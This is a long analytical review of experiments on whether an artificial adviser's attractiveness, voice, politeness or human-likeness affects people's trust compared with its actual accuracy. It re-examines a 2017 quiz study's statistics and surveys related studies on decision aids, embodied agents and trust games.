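Each face offered the same number of right and wrong suggestions overall, so the number offered does not distort comparisons between the two faces. These comparisons give weak evidence that attractiveness had an effect. Participants spent less time on questions with the attractive agents (p = .022), perhaps because they checked less or because the attractive voices spoke faster. They may also have accepted more of the attractive agents' right suggestions (p = .064), and the interaction with reliability suggests that this happened mainly when the agent was reliable (p = .047). The most direct test of the researchers' conclusion is to compare the reliable attractive agent with the reliable neutral one. In describing their follow-up tests, the researchers do not report a significant difference between these two in suggestions accepted or time spent, yet they conclude that participants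 treated them significantly differently.

A face gives no clue to which suggestions are right, so an increase in right suggestions accepted, with no increase in wrong ones, need not mean better judgement. If the pattern is not due to chance, participants may have been readier to try the attractive agent's suggestions and used the search engine to weed out the wrong ones. They may also have asked for its advice more often. Yuksel and colleagues say that participants heard the same number of suggestions from every agent, because requests for advice did not differ significantly. This is a risky assumption, as the p-values for requests were .078, .076 and .049. A few extra requests might account for the extra right suggestions that participants accepted.

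### What six suggestions reveal

Reliability had no clear effect on the ratings, which is surprising because people usually trust more accurate systems more. But participants had very little evidence of how accurate each agent was. Suppose a user knows that an agent is right either 83% or 50% of the time, and hears six suggestions from it. If the agent's reliability is r, the probability of a particular run with k right suggestions is r^k × (1 − r)^(6 − k). Dividing the probability at 83% by the probability at 50% gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the run favours 83% over 50%.

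Five right out of six: (0.833⁵ × 0.167) / 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.0670 / 0.0156 ≈ 4.3 to 1 in favour of 83%

Three right out of six: 0.5⁶ / (0.833³ × 0.167³) ≈ 0.0156 / 0.00268 ≈ 5.8 to 1 in favour of 50%

A user who initially thought both levels equally likely should become about 81% sure that the first agent was the better kind and about 85% sure that the second was the worse kind. This is useful evidence, but far from conclusive. These percentages also overstate what participants could infer, since nobody had told them that there were only two levels. Without that information, five right out of six is compatible with a reliability from about 36% to nearly 100%, and three out of six with one from about 12% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The participants also had to hear all six suggestions, notice which were right and remember them, while working under a 40-second time limit and answering nine other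 questions.

The higher ratings for the attractive agents still need an explanation. Participants could in principle have counted each agent's mistakes, and they could judge how accurate an agent had been without guessing its long-run accuracy. Their higher ratings for the attractive agents are some evidence that people rely on looks when they haven't kept count, but don't show that people would do so with a clear record in front of them.

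People do respond strongly to reliability when the differences are large and easy to see. In *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021) had 35 people answer two sets of 50 quiz questions, each set with a different animated face as the agent. When a participant moved the cursor over an answer, the agent reacted with expressions ranging from a big smile and firm nod to a frown and shake of the head. A cooperative agent gave its most positive reaction to the right answer on 80% of questions, and an uncooperative agent on 20%.

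Participants rated the agents on a ten-item version of the Trust in Automation Scale, scored from 10 to 70. The first agent scored 47.66 on average if it was cooperative and 18.05 if it was not, a gap of about three standard deviations. The questions started easy so that people could judge the agent, and the cooperative agent got at most two of the first ten wrong. Getting eight out of ten right is about 4,100 times as likely for an agent that is right 80% of the time as for one that is right 20% of the time. In the earlier experiment, the corresponding ratio for a reliable agent's record was 4.3.

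Some of Moradinezhad and Solovey's participants over-trusted the agents even on questions they could answer themselves. Asked about a famous escape artist, one participant knew the answer was Harry Houdini but switched to a wrong answer because the agent favoured it. The researchers did not vary how attractive the agents were, so they could not say whether a better-looking agent would have misled more people.

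Their results also raise a problem for experiments in which one person meets several agents. Participants who worked with two equally cooperative agents gave the first an average of 44.3 and the second 35.7, and people trusted a cooperative agent more if they had also worked with an uncooperative one. Yuksel and colleagues varied the order of their agents, which stops such effects from consistently favouring one of them. But each participant saw both the attractive and the neutral face twice, and each face gave five right suggestions in one set and three in the other. Over the whole session, both faces were therefore right eight times out of twelve.

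The researchers told participants to treat each set's agent as new, but that is hard to do when the face is the same. Any impression carried over from one set to the other would have made the ratings of the reliable and less reliable versions of a face more similar. It would not have removed the difference between the attractive and neutral agents, because they always had different faces. The design may therefore have hidden an effect of reliability but not one of attractiveness. Giving each agent its own face, and varying which faces were reliable across participants, would have solved this.

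### Which factor matters more?

It is tempting to reason that because attractiveness had a significant effect on trust and reliability did not, attractiveness must matter more. That doesn't follow. The two effects might differ only slightly, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. To compare them, researchers have to test the difference between the effects. In a 2 × 2 design this turns out to be simple. Call the average ratings of the four agents RA (reliable, attractive), RN (reliable, neutral), LA (less reliable, attractive) and LN (less reliable, neutral). Then:

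Effect of attractiveness = ½[(RA + LA) − (RN + LN)]

Effect of reliability = ½[(RA + RN) − (LA + LN)]

Difference between the two effects = LA − RN

Participants rated the less reliable attractive agent as more accurate than the reliable neutral one (p = .006), but Yuksel and colleagues found no significant difference in rated trust between the two. Their data therefore support the claim that attractiveness is "more important" than reliability for perceived accuracy, but not for trust, which was the subject of their hypothesis.

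Even a clear difference between the effects of attractiveness and reliability would apply only to the levels the researchers chose. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 percentage points of reliability add 0.1 to a trust rating and every point of rated attractiveness adds 0.5. Going from 50% to 83% reliability would add 0.33, and raising attractiveness by 0.9 points, as in this experiment, would add 0.45, so attractiveness would seem to matter more. But if the researchers had compared agents that were right 20% and 80% of the time, reliability would have added 0.6 and seemed to matter more, even though each point of either factor had the same effect as before.

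Participants gave the attractive faces an average of 4.8 out of 7 and the neutral ones 3.9. The voices were even closer, at 4.3 and 3.9. The improvement in looks had more effect on the ratings than a rise of 33 percentage points in reliability. The two changes have no common unit, so we can't say that the smaller one had the larger effect, which would have strengthened the researchers' case. The gap between the faces covers only 15% of the rating scale, but it is also nearly one standard deviation of the face ratings, which psychologists would normally call large.

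Comparing two specific agents helps a designer choose between them. For a more general answer, researchers could vary both factors over many levels and work out, for example, how many percentage points of accuracy make up for one point of attractiveness. Two levels of each factor are not enough for that, because the trade-off may change along the scale. Raising an agent's accuracy from 50% to 60% may affect trust very differently from raising it from 89% to 99%.

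### Was it really attractiveness?

The attractive voices also sounded more human, so participants' preference for human-likeness, rather than attractiveness, may explain the effect on the ratings. Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge this.

The faces pose a similar problem. Each participant saw only one attractive face and one neutral one, and the experiment used only two of each. Any other difference between the attractive and neutral faces, such as facial trustworthiness or how the two laboratories produced their images, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of attractiveness. Using dozens of faces would help because other differences would tend to average out, whereas additional participants would still be judging the same few faces.

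### Errors in the statistics

The paper has some inconsistencies, although none overturns its main results. For two of the ratings, the F-value in the text differs from the one in the table. The researchers also report an effect size, partial eta squared, which equals F / (F + 18) in this design, so readers can check which F-value each effect size came from.

| Effect of attractiveness on | F in the text | Effect size it implies | F in the table | Effect size it implies | Effect size reported |
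|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | 11.473 | .389 | 9.642 | .349 | .389 |
| Rated accuracy | 26.645 | .597 | 18.731 | .510 | .510 |

The text fits for trust, and the table fits for accuracy, so neither is right throughout. All four F-values are significant.

The tests of whether participants found the attractive agents more attractive contain another error. The researchers report t(37) = 2.03 for both the faces and the voices, but the same t cannot produce the two different p-values they report, .00005 for the faces and .02 for the voices. The threshold for significance with 37 degrees of freedom is 2.03, so they probably copied the threshold in place of the result. The p-values correspond to a t of about 4.6 for the faces and 2.4 for the voices. The 37 degrees of freedom also imply 38 pairs of ratings from 19 people, so the test seems to have counted everyone twice, which makes the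 evidence look stronger than it is.

The text reports no difference in timeouts between agents, but the table gives p = .017 for the effect of reliability. The researchers treat weaker results, such as p = .027 for wrong answers, as significant. Two unrelated measures, wrong suggestions accepted and time spent, have the same figures for the interaction (F = 0.073, p = .790), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

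The table contains 27 tests, and on average one or two of them would fall below .05 by chance even if nothing in the experiment had any effect. The effect of attractiveness on rated accuracy survives a strict correction for this. The effect on rated trust does not, although there is a better case for judging it by itself than there is for the others, because the hypothesis was about trust. Interactions with p-values like .047 and .049 often disappear when someone repeats an experiment. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 19 people, an observed difference must be at least 0.48 standard deviations to be significant, so a smaller true effect can reach significance only if chance inflates it.

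### Related tests

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly, or repeated it with more people, more suggestions and a different face for each agent.

An older study, *Do People Trust Their Eyes More Than Ears?* (Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy, 2005), compared the effects of appearance and expertise in a similar quiz with human advisers. The researchers gave 160 people a choice of two advisers on each of 30 very difficult questions, and paid them according to how many they got right. One adviser always appeared as plain text. The other appeared as a video, a voice recording, an animated avatar or a photograph with text. The researchers recorded the same woman before and after training to create one adviser who was right 36% of the time and another who was right 80% of the time. Participants did not learn which answers were right until the end, so they had to rely on clues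 such as how confident an adviser seemed.

Expertise clearly affected which adviser participants asked (F = 51.56, p < .001), while the type of presentation had a much weaker effect (F = 2.50, p = .062). This is the opposite of the pattern in the 2017 ratings, but Riegelsberger and colleagues made expertise differ by 44 percentage points and did not vary attractiveness, so we cannot tell from the two experiments which factor matters more. However, when the worse adviser appeared on video or as a voice, participants asked her almost as often as they asked the expert who appeared as text. On a final question worth extra money, they turned to the adviser with a face or voice more often than before. A photograph made the adviser seem friendlier than text alone did, but it did not make participants more likely to ask the worse adviser.

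## Laboratory studies of decision aids that vary in appearance, manner and accuracy

Several other laboratory studies have varied how a fallible computer aid looks, sounds or behaves, and measured whether people trusted it or followed its advice. They varied human-likeness, manners and cuteness, but none varied attractiveness on its own. They often gave people far more suggestions than the six per round in the 2017 quiz. Appearance again tended to change people's ratings, but it had a smaller and less consistent effect on their decisions.

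### Identifying ships through a periscope

The submarine experiment by Carter and colleagues is especially useful because it measured discrimination (d′), which most such studies leave out. Ninety-eight Australian undergraduates viewed 96 ships through a simulated periscope, and the researchers analysed results from 93 of the students. An assistant called SAM identified each ship's class (warship or merchant vessel) and its heading, from eight options. Participants could accept SAM's answer or reject it and enter both items by hand, and they got immediate feedback. SAM was right half the time overall: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog.

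Each participant worked with one version of SAM, which appeared on screen as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To choose the robot, the researchers showed ten pictures of robots to 50 online workers and used the one they most often picked as competent and trustworthy. SAM's voice came from recordings of one man, altered to sound slightly robotic. The voice was monotone, varied in pitch at random, or varied in pitch with SAM's accuracy, falling on whatever SAM had right and rising, as in a question, on whatever it had wrong.

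| Version of SAM | Discrimination (d′) | Rated trust | Confidence in accepted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 |
| Informative voice | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 |
| Random inflections | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Monotone | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 |

Someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers would accept about 92% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones at a d′ of 2.87, and about 94% and 6% at a d′ of 3.06. The equivalent figures are about 99% and 1% for the informative voice, and 85% and 15% for the monotone.

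The researchers tested these differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The d′ scores were 3.7 times as likely if the robot's picture had no effect as if it had one, and the trust ratings were 4.4 times as likely. This is moderate evidence that the picture had no effect on either measure. For confidence the factor was only 1.7, which is too weak to support a conclusion.

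The voice result is less impressive than it looks, because SAM's pitch rose on every mistake and on nothing else. The researchers told participants in that group what the rise meant and made them practise until they could hear it. With only one other class to choose from, the rise also gave away the right answer. An adviser that could detect its own mistakes this reliably could avoid most of them. The experiment shows that people can use a perfect error signal, but a real agent's uncertainty is a much rougher guide to its mistakes.

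Participants who heard the other voices also had some guide to SAM's reliability, because the researchers warned everyone that it struggled in haze and "super-struggles in fog, especially at far ranges". Someone who accepted every answer in clear weather, rejected every answer in fog and guessed at random in haze would have a d′ of about 1.93, close to the scores of the monotone and random groups. Those groups could have done much better. SAM's error rates imply that in haze it was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones, so participants could have predicted every mistake from the view through the periscope.

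Few participants seem to have worked this out. The group with random inflections did no better on the last 16 ships than on the first 16, and it was unclear whether the monotone group improved. This is a problem for the expectation model, which assumes that experience replaces first impressions. Users may fail to learn an aid's weak spots even with immediate feedback and visible clues.

It is also unclear whether participants took much notice of SAM's picture. They rated the robot and the lens as equally human-like, but 17 other people who were later shown both pictures rated the robot as much more human-like. Carter and colleagues' explanation is that people find it hard to rate human-likeness without a comparison. But most users of a product also see only one agent, whereas everyone in the 2017 quiz saw both an attractive and a neutral face. That contrast may have made looks count for more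 than they would in ordinary use.

Even if the manipulation had worked, the study would have tested human-likeness and facial trustworthiness, not beauty. Carter and colleagues also did not report the criterion, so they might have missed the most likely effect of a face, which is to lower the criterion and leave d′ unchanged. And if a face accounts for 2% of the variation in trust, an ordinary significance test with only 93 people would detect the effect less than a third of the time.

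Rated trust did not follow d′ closely. The informative voice received higher trust ratings than the monotone, but the evidence that it was trusted more than random inflections was negligible (a Bayes factor of 1.2), although the paper's abstract calls its advantage decisive. Higher trust was clearly associated with better decisions only among people who heard the informative voice, which signalled the aid's mistakes (r = 0.57 between trust and d′). Among those who heard random inflections, trust and d′ were uncorrelated (r = −0.001).

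### A doctor's face on a health app

A simpler experiment, reported in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012), did find that a picture changed behaviour. The participants were 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic. They imagined that they had recently learned they had type 2 diabetes, and answered 30 questions about managing it. A third of each age group had no help. The rest had a mock smartphone app that was right on 20 questions and wrong on ten. The app showed a picture of either gears or a smiling young woman doctor.

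Participants could agree with the app, or disagree and choose from four answers. They could also peek at the other answers before deciding, but lost 30 seconds if they did. After each question, they found out whether they had been right. The researchers scored reliance from 1, for disagreeing without a peek, to 4, for agreeing without one.

| | Students, gears | Students, doctor | Older adults, gears | Older adults, doctor |
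|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Reliance (1–4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Right answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| Seconds per question | 43 | 27 | 78 | 76 |

The doctor's picture raised the students' trust by about 0.9 standard deviations but made no difference to the older adults' trust. Reliance rose in both age groups (F = 11.06). Pak and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.90 for this increase, but the F-value implies about 0.18. That is still a large effect for one picture, though each column of the table represents only 15 people.

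It is harder to tell whether the extra reliance was over-trust, because the score includes agreement with both right and wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two pictures. But people who saw the doctor got 65% or 66% of the questions right, when agreeing every time would have got them 67%. Their own judgement did not improve on the app's advice, which was wrong on a third of the questions, even though all the information they needed was on the screen. The students also spent much less time on each question with the doctor, which may mean they examined her advice less closely.

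The researchers deliberately made the two pictures as different as they could. The doctor was human, smiling, young and female, and she seemed to have medical training, which is a reason to trust a health app regardless of its adviser's looks. Any of these differences could explain the result. Pak and colleagues suggest the older adults might have responded more to a doctor closer to their own age.

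Participants' trust in the app relative to their confidence in their own choice also seemed to matter. They agreed with the app 80% of the time when they rated their trust at least as high as their confidence, and 34% of the time when they rated it lower. But they gave both ratings after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just overruled an app is likely to report more confidence in their own answer than in the app.

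### Asking for advice and taking it

A face can also affect whether people ask for advice. In Kulms and Kopp (2016), *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation*, 55 people played a puzzle similar to Tetris with a partner that offered nine suggestions over three games. The partner was either a plain computer or an animated figure. It suggested either the best place for the next block or the worst one, which left gaps in the puzzle. Players saw a suggestion only if they asked for it, and could use it or ignore it.

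People adopted 4.4 of the nine suggestions on average when the advice was good and 0.9 when it was bad. They also rated the good adviser as more competent (3.29 against 2.33 out of 5) and more trustworthy (3.35 against 2.60). The animated figure had no significant effect on how many suggestions people adopted, but it led them to ask for their first suggestion sooner, after an average of 1.2 offers instead of 1.8. It may also have led them to ignore fewer offers overall (3.0 against 4.0), but this difference was not significant.

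The figure therefore affected engagement more than reliance. This gives some support to Yuksel and colleagues' hope that an appealing agent can get people to consider good advice. It is reassuring that the figure didn't also persuade players to follow bad advice, but they could see for themselves that a block was in the wrong place. People with medical or legal questions often can't tell for themselves that the advice is wrong.

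A follow-up by Kulms and Kopp (2019), *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual character and a human partner, and found a similar split between ratings and behaviour. People reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they adopted it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians, a task with much graver imagined stakes. They trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots only slightly more than the least human-like one.

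### Polite and rude machines

An automated system can make a good or bad impression even without a face or voice. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, tested 16 people, some of them pilots, on a flight simulator. Participants flew the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system sent text messages about possible engine faults. The polite version gave five seconds' warning, stayed silent if the user was already making the right check and waited for one check to finish before requesting another. The rude version interrupted without warning and hurried the user. The system gave correct advice on either six or eight out of ten faults.

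People diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable system (p < .01) and with the polite one (p < .05). Their trust ratings showed the same pattern. They did almost as well with a polite system that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time, though with only 16 people this comparison is very rough. They diagnosed the most faults correctly with the polite 80% system and trusted it most.

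Parasuraman and Miller's study is the closest parallel to the 2017 claim that presentation can matter as much as reliability, but it doesn't show that politeness caused over-trust. They counted correct diagnoses, not how often people accepted wrong advice, and over-trust would have made the diagnoses worse. The polite system may also have helped for reasons unrelated to trust, because interruptions distract people who are busy flying. The researchers tried to rule this out by sending general reminders instead of specific instructions. The intrusiveness of the reminders made no significant difference to diagnoses or trust, but only four people took that test.

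*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) again compared good and bad manners in a system without a human-like character, at 60% and 80% reliability. Bad manners made people rely on the system more and increased automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine instead of checking. This improved results when the system was right 80% of the time and recommended a specific action, but it also increased users' workload and lowered their self-confidence.

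The two experiments are compatible if people dislike an aid that nags them but follow its advice anyway. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would then expect the rude system to cause less over-reliance, but it might cause more.

### Following and forgiving bad advice

Accuracy made a much larger difference to behaviour in a quiz by Moradinezhad and Solovey, in which animated faces smiled and nodded at some answers and frowned at others. In the first set of 50 questions, participants chose the answer that got the biggest smile 41 times if the agent was cooperative and 14 times if it was not. In the second set, the figures were 44 and 17. Participants with a cooperative agent got about 82% of the questions right in both sets. Those with an uncooperative agent got 52% right in the first set and 45% in the second.

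Participants accepted many wrong answers, even though these averages seem reasonable for agents that smiled most at the right answer on 80% and 20% of questions. A cooperative agent endorsed a wrong answer about ten times per set, so participants who followed it 44 times must have accepted at least four of those ten on average. An uncooperative agent endorsed only about ten right answers, so participants who followed it 17 times accepted at least seven wrong ones.

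Some of these mistakes were on easy questions. In a preliminary test without an agent, more than 85% of people answered each of the first ten questions correctly. In the main experiment, participants got an average of 0.7 of the ten wrong with a cooperative agent and 1.6 with an uncooperative one in the first set, and 1.2 and 2.4 in the second. They therefore got about one more easy question in ten wrong with a misleading face than with a helpful one. The evidence of harm is weaker when the comparison is with having no agent, since people answering alone could already have averaged up to 1.5 errors.

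One participant made the opposite mistake. This person saw a cooperative agent endorse a wrong answer to an early question that they could answer themselves, and never trusted it again. They then got many questions wrong because they avoided the answers it favoured. Moradinezhad and Solovey give this as an example of primacy bias, the tendency to remember and favour whatever comes first. The question may also have mattered because it was easy for this person. In an earlier experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, people were more likely to reject an aid's advice if it made errors on easy tasks. Obvious errors can apparently reduce trust more than subtle ones, regardless of how often the aid is right.

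Human-likeness may soften that reaction. In three experiments reported in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, especially when there was more uncertainty. Moradinezhad and Solovey describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people trusted the computer more than the avatar at first but lost trust in it faster.

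The researchers call this effect "trust resilience". It is useful when a good adviser performs badly for a short time, but trust that survives a lasting fall in reliability is over-trust. The finding conflicts with Carter and colleagues' prediction that the benefits of a human-like appearance fade quickly as users see errors. The differences between the agents largely disappeared when all of them responded to their failures by trying to repair trust in human-like ways.

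Cuteness can have a similar effect. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, ran seven experiments in three studies on AI assistants in tourism and hospitality. They found that a cute appearance, a cute voice and a cute way of talking each made customers more tolerant when the assistant failed. The effect came partly from the tenderness customers felt and partly from how well they expected the assistant to perform. It also depended on how serious the failure was and whether customers were short of time.

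People can tolerate an assistant's mistakes without trusting it. A guest may forgive a charming assistant for booking the wrong restaurant and still check the next booking. These experiments do not establish that customers accepted more wrong advice. But if users who forgive a mistake go on using the assistant without extra care, cuteness could prolong their over-trust.

### Users who do well rate the agent more highly

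People's opinion of an agent also depends on how well they themselves perform. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people searched a series of dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Its sensor readings followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version did better or worse because of their own decisions to follow or ignore its advice.

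Participants who made more correct decisions later rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for which version they had and how often they followed its advice. In the first experiment, with 199 people in this analysis and 24 decisions each, each additional correct decision was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 159 people and 45 decisions each, the difference was 0.10 points. The results for the robot's perceived ability and integrity were weaker and less consistent.

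Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who feel good about their own results may credit the robot with better qualities. But the researchers did not assign anyone to succeed or fail, so the link could have another explanation. Attentive people may have both made better decisions and formed a more favorable view of the robot, for instance because they read its messages more carefully.

This makes trust ratings harder to interpret in any experiment where people can see how well they are doing. SAM's informative voice helped people make better decisions, so they may have trusted it more partly because they were pleased with their scores. Participants in the 2017 quiz also saw whether each answer was right, so their ratings of the agents could partly reflect how well they had done in each round.

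### Pooled results

The meta-analysis of 25 studies that Carter and colleagues cite is *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007). Adding a face accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in results, and making an agent behave more realistically had a smaller effect. The effects were significantly larger on what people said in questionnaires and interviews than on what they did.

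Later papers disagree about the size of that gap. Carter and colleagues report 2% of the variation for both ratings and behaviour. Pak and colleagues report correlations of 0.16 for ratings and 0.09 for performance, or 2.6% and 0.8% of the variation (they misprint the second figure as 0.008%). Pak and colleagues' figures fit better with Yee and colleagues' own summary, and correspond to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in ratings and a fifth in performance.

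Neither figure measures over-trust. The behavioural results covered outcomes such as task performance and memory, which can improve or get worse without any change in how often people accept wrong advice. Most of the comparisons were between a face and no face, so they don't show whether a beautiful face works better than a plain one. The studies date from 1996 to 2005, when animated agents were much cruder.

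In a newer meta-analysis, *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies of avatars with different levels of realism, with 2,343 participants in total. People rated highly realistic avatars as more attractive than moderately realistic ones (p = .008) and cartoon-like ones (p = .012). They also rated highly realistic avatars as more trustworthy than cartoon-like ones, but this difference was only just significant (p = .046).

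All of these outcomes were ratings, and in some of the studies the avatars represented the participants themselves, not agents that gave them advice. Realism also increased both attractiveness and perceived trustworthiness, so the pooled data can't show whether people trusted the realistic avatars more because they looked more human or because they were more attractive.

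## Trust games with faces, voices and track records

In the trust game, players respond to both a partner's looks and a partner's past conduct by sending more or less money, so the two effects can be compared. That comparison is hard when looks mostly affect ratings and accuracy mostly affects how many suggestions people accept.

### How the game works

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the standard version in 1995, and Suo, Guo and Shen (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Trustworthy Face and Attractive Appearance on Trust*, explain it step by step. A sender receives an amount x and passes some part of it, y, to a partner. The experimenter triples the money on the way, so the partner gets 3y and then decides how much, z, to return. They finish with:

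Sender: x − y + z

Partner: 3y − z

Suppose the sender has £10 and passes £6, which becomes £18. If the partner returns half, the sender ends up with £13 and the partner with £9. If the partner keeps everything, the sender has only £4. A purely selfish partner would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would pass nothing. Real players are more trusting. In the first round of Suo and colleagues' experiment, before anyone saw a photograph, senders passed 57% of their money on average.

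The game also provides a standard for over-trust. A sender makes a profit only if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount, so sending money to someone who usually returns less is a mistake, unless the sender means it as a gift.

### Faces with and without a track record

*Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) offers the clearest comparison of looks and conduct. The researchers started with 20 computer-generated faces with no hair, identical skin and neutral expressions. They then used a computer model of facial trustworthiness to make two versions of each face, one that looked much more trustworthy than the original and one much less.

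In the first study, 15 people played one round with each of the 40 faces. They had 100 virtual pounds per round and did not find out what their partners returned. On average, they sent 61.91 units to the trustworthy-looking faces, 42% more than the 43.69 they sent to the untrustworthy-looking ones. Thirteen of the 15 favoured the trustworthy-looking faces.

In the second study, 52 people saw a track record beside each partner's face, shown as a grid of nine blue squares. Each square stood for one of the partner's past decisions, with darker shades for more generous returns. The record affected how much participants sent far more than the face did. They sent an average of 67.39 units to partners with a good record and 20.65 to those with a bad one, compared with 45.2 to trustworthy-looking partners and 42.4 to untrustworthy-looking ones.

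In some rounds, players saw a track record without a face. Compared with these rounds, a trustworthy-looking face added 1.57 units and an untrustworthy-looking one subtracted 1.83, so the two kinds of face contributed about equally to the small remaining effect.

The records had far more influence than the faces, even though the faces varied very widely and the records were fairly moderate. The two versions of each face lay three standard deviations either side of the original on the model's scale. The researchers chose records that volunteers had rated between 2.5 and 3 or between 5 and 5.5 out of 7 for trustworthiness.

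The 6% premium is an average across partners with good and bad records. Rezlescu and colleagues found no significant evidence that the face's effect depended on the partner's record. If a trustworthy-looking face added the same 2.8 units for both, the premium would be proportionally larger for partners with a bad record (about 14%) than for those with a good one (about 4%).

A third study tested whether people would ignore faces when more money was at stake. Twenty people had £5 to invest in each round, and the researchers paid out on one round chosen at random. Each person saw only one version of each face. They sent 40% more to the trustworthy-looking partners, an average of £2.80 compared with £2.00 for the others.

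These faces varied in how trustworthy they looked, not in beauty, although the two may be hard to separate. In a follow-up, people rated the faces on a scale from angry to happy, giving the trustworthy-looking versions 5.9 out of 7 and the others 3.6.

The players also thought they were dealing with people. The researchers photographed each participant, turned the photograph into a computer-generated face like the ones in the game, and pretended to upload it for the other players to see. They also staged a delay while these players supposedly joined. In interviews after the first study, every participant said they had believed the partners were real. People might respond less to the face of a partner they knew to be artificial. The robot and AI labels in Oksanen and colleagues' game made no difference, but those opponents had no faces.

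### The beauty premium and the beauty penalty

Dorsey's *Rice study suggests people are more trusting of attractive strangers* describes a 2006 paper on attractiveness by Rick Wilson and Catherine Eckel. They had 206 American students play the trust game using photographs of one another, which a separate group rated for attractiveness. Senders passed more money to attractive partners, an effect called the beauty premium, even after the researchers accounted for gender, race, facial expression, glasses and jewellery.

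Attractive people did worse as senders. Their partners expected more money from them. Partners who received less than they expected punished the sender by returning less, and they punished attractive senders more heavily than other senders. Attractive people sent more than others on average but got less back, which Wilson calls a "beauty penalty".

The penalty supports the idea that good looks can backfire by raising expectations. It is weaker evidence that users would abandon a good-looking agent after a few errors, because a player who punishes a disappointing sender by returning less keeps the difference, while a user who stops consulting a useful agent loses its help.

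Suo and colleagues studied attractiveness and facial trustworthiness with 120 students in Shanghai, half of them senders. Each sender saw photographs of ten partners and decided how much money to pass to each. Eight students from another university had rated the photographs on 11-point scales. Senders passed about 5.5 percentage points more of their money for each extra point of attractiveness, and about 4.7 percentage points more for each extra point of trustworthiness. Afterwards, 72% of the senders said they had considered whether the partner looked good, and 88% whether the partner looked trustworthy.

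The researchers tested ratings of beauty and facial trustworthiness in separate statistical models. If the same faces scored highly on both, the apparent effect of either rating could be due to the other, so these figures do not show that each has its own effect.

In Shanghai, attractive partners tended to return a smaller share of what they had, so senders who favoured them were making a mistake. Partners with trustworthy-looking faces returned neither more nor less than anyone else. In Wilson and Eckel's experiment, by contrast, attractive partners tended to return more. *The Appearance of Trust* (McCaig, 2023) describes a later study in which Wilson and Eckel paid people to predict from photographs how trustworthy the earlier players had been. The participants rarely did better than chance, and attractiveness, gender and skin colour all influenced their guesses.

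### Learning from experience

Most users of an artificial agent never see a summary of its record and have to learn from its behaviour. Repeated trust games are closer to this situation. Suo and colleagues describe one by Yu, Saleem and Gonzalez (2014), in which senders passed more to trustworthy-looking partners in early rounds, whether or not those partners returned money. In later rounds, they passed more to partners who returned money, regardless of appearance.

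In an earlier 15-round game that Rezlescu and colleagues discuss, facial trustworthiness had no significant effect overall. But among partners who returned money, the trustworthy-looking ones still received more. Looking trustworthy did not help partners who kept the money.

In *Trusting the Voice?* (Zhong and Shang, 2026), 60 women heard 24 men each pronounce three vowels. Other people had rated half of the men's voices as attractive and half as unattractive. The women chose how much to invest in each man, learned whether he had kept everything or returned half, and then said how much they would invest if they met him again. They invested more in the men with attractive voices at first, but the difference disappeared after a single clear outcome. However, the second investment was only imaginary. Zhong and Shang also cite an earlier experiment in which people kept investing in attractive-sounding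 partners who had returned nothing.

### Accents and synthetic voices

The experiments with artificial partners used voices more often than faces. In *Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018), people played 20 rounds with each of two computer agents. The generous agent always returned more than the player had invested, and the mean agent returned less. Before each round, the agent spoke a sentence recorded by a human speaker. *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023) repeated the game with four accents and 83 players. The table shows the average investment per round, out of £8. "Standard" is the non-regional accent of southern England, which British listeners associate with a higher social class.

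| Experiment | Accent | Generous agent | Mean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, first | Standard | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| | Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 |
| 2018, second | Standard | £5.81 | £3.05 |
| | Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 |
| 2023 | Standard | £6.29 | £2.72 |
| | Plymouth | £6.01 | £2.41 |
| | London | £5.98 | £2.45 |
| | Birmingham | £6.29 | £2.09 |

The agent's behaviour affected how much players invested far more than its accent did. In 2023, players invested an average of £6.14 with generous agents and £2.40 with mean ones, a gap of £3.74. The largest gap between accents, averaged over both kinds of agent, was £0.41.

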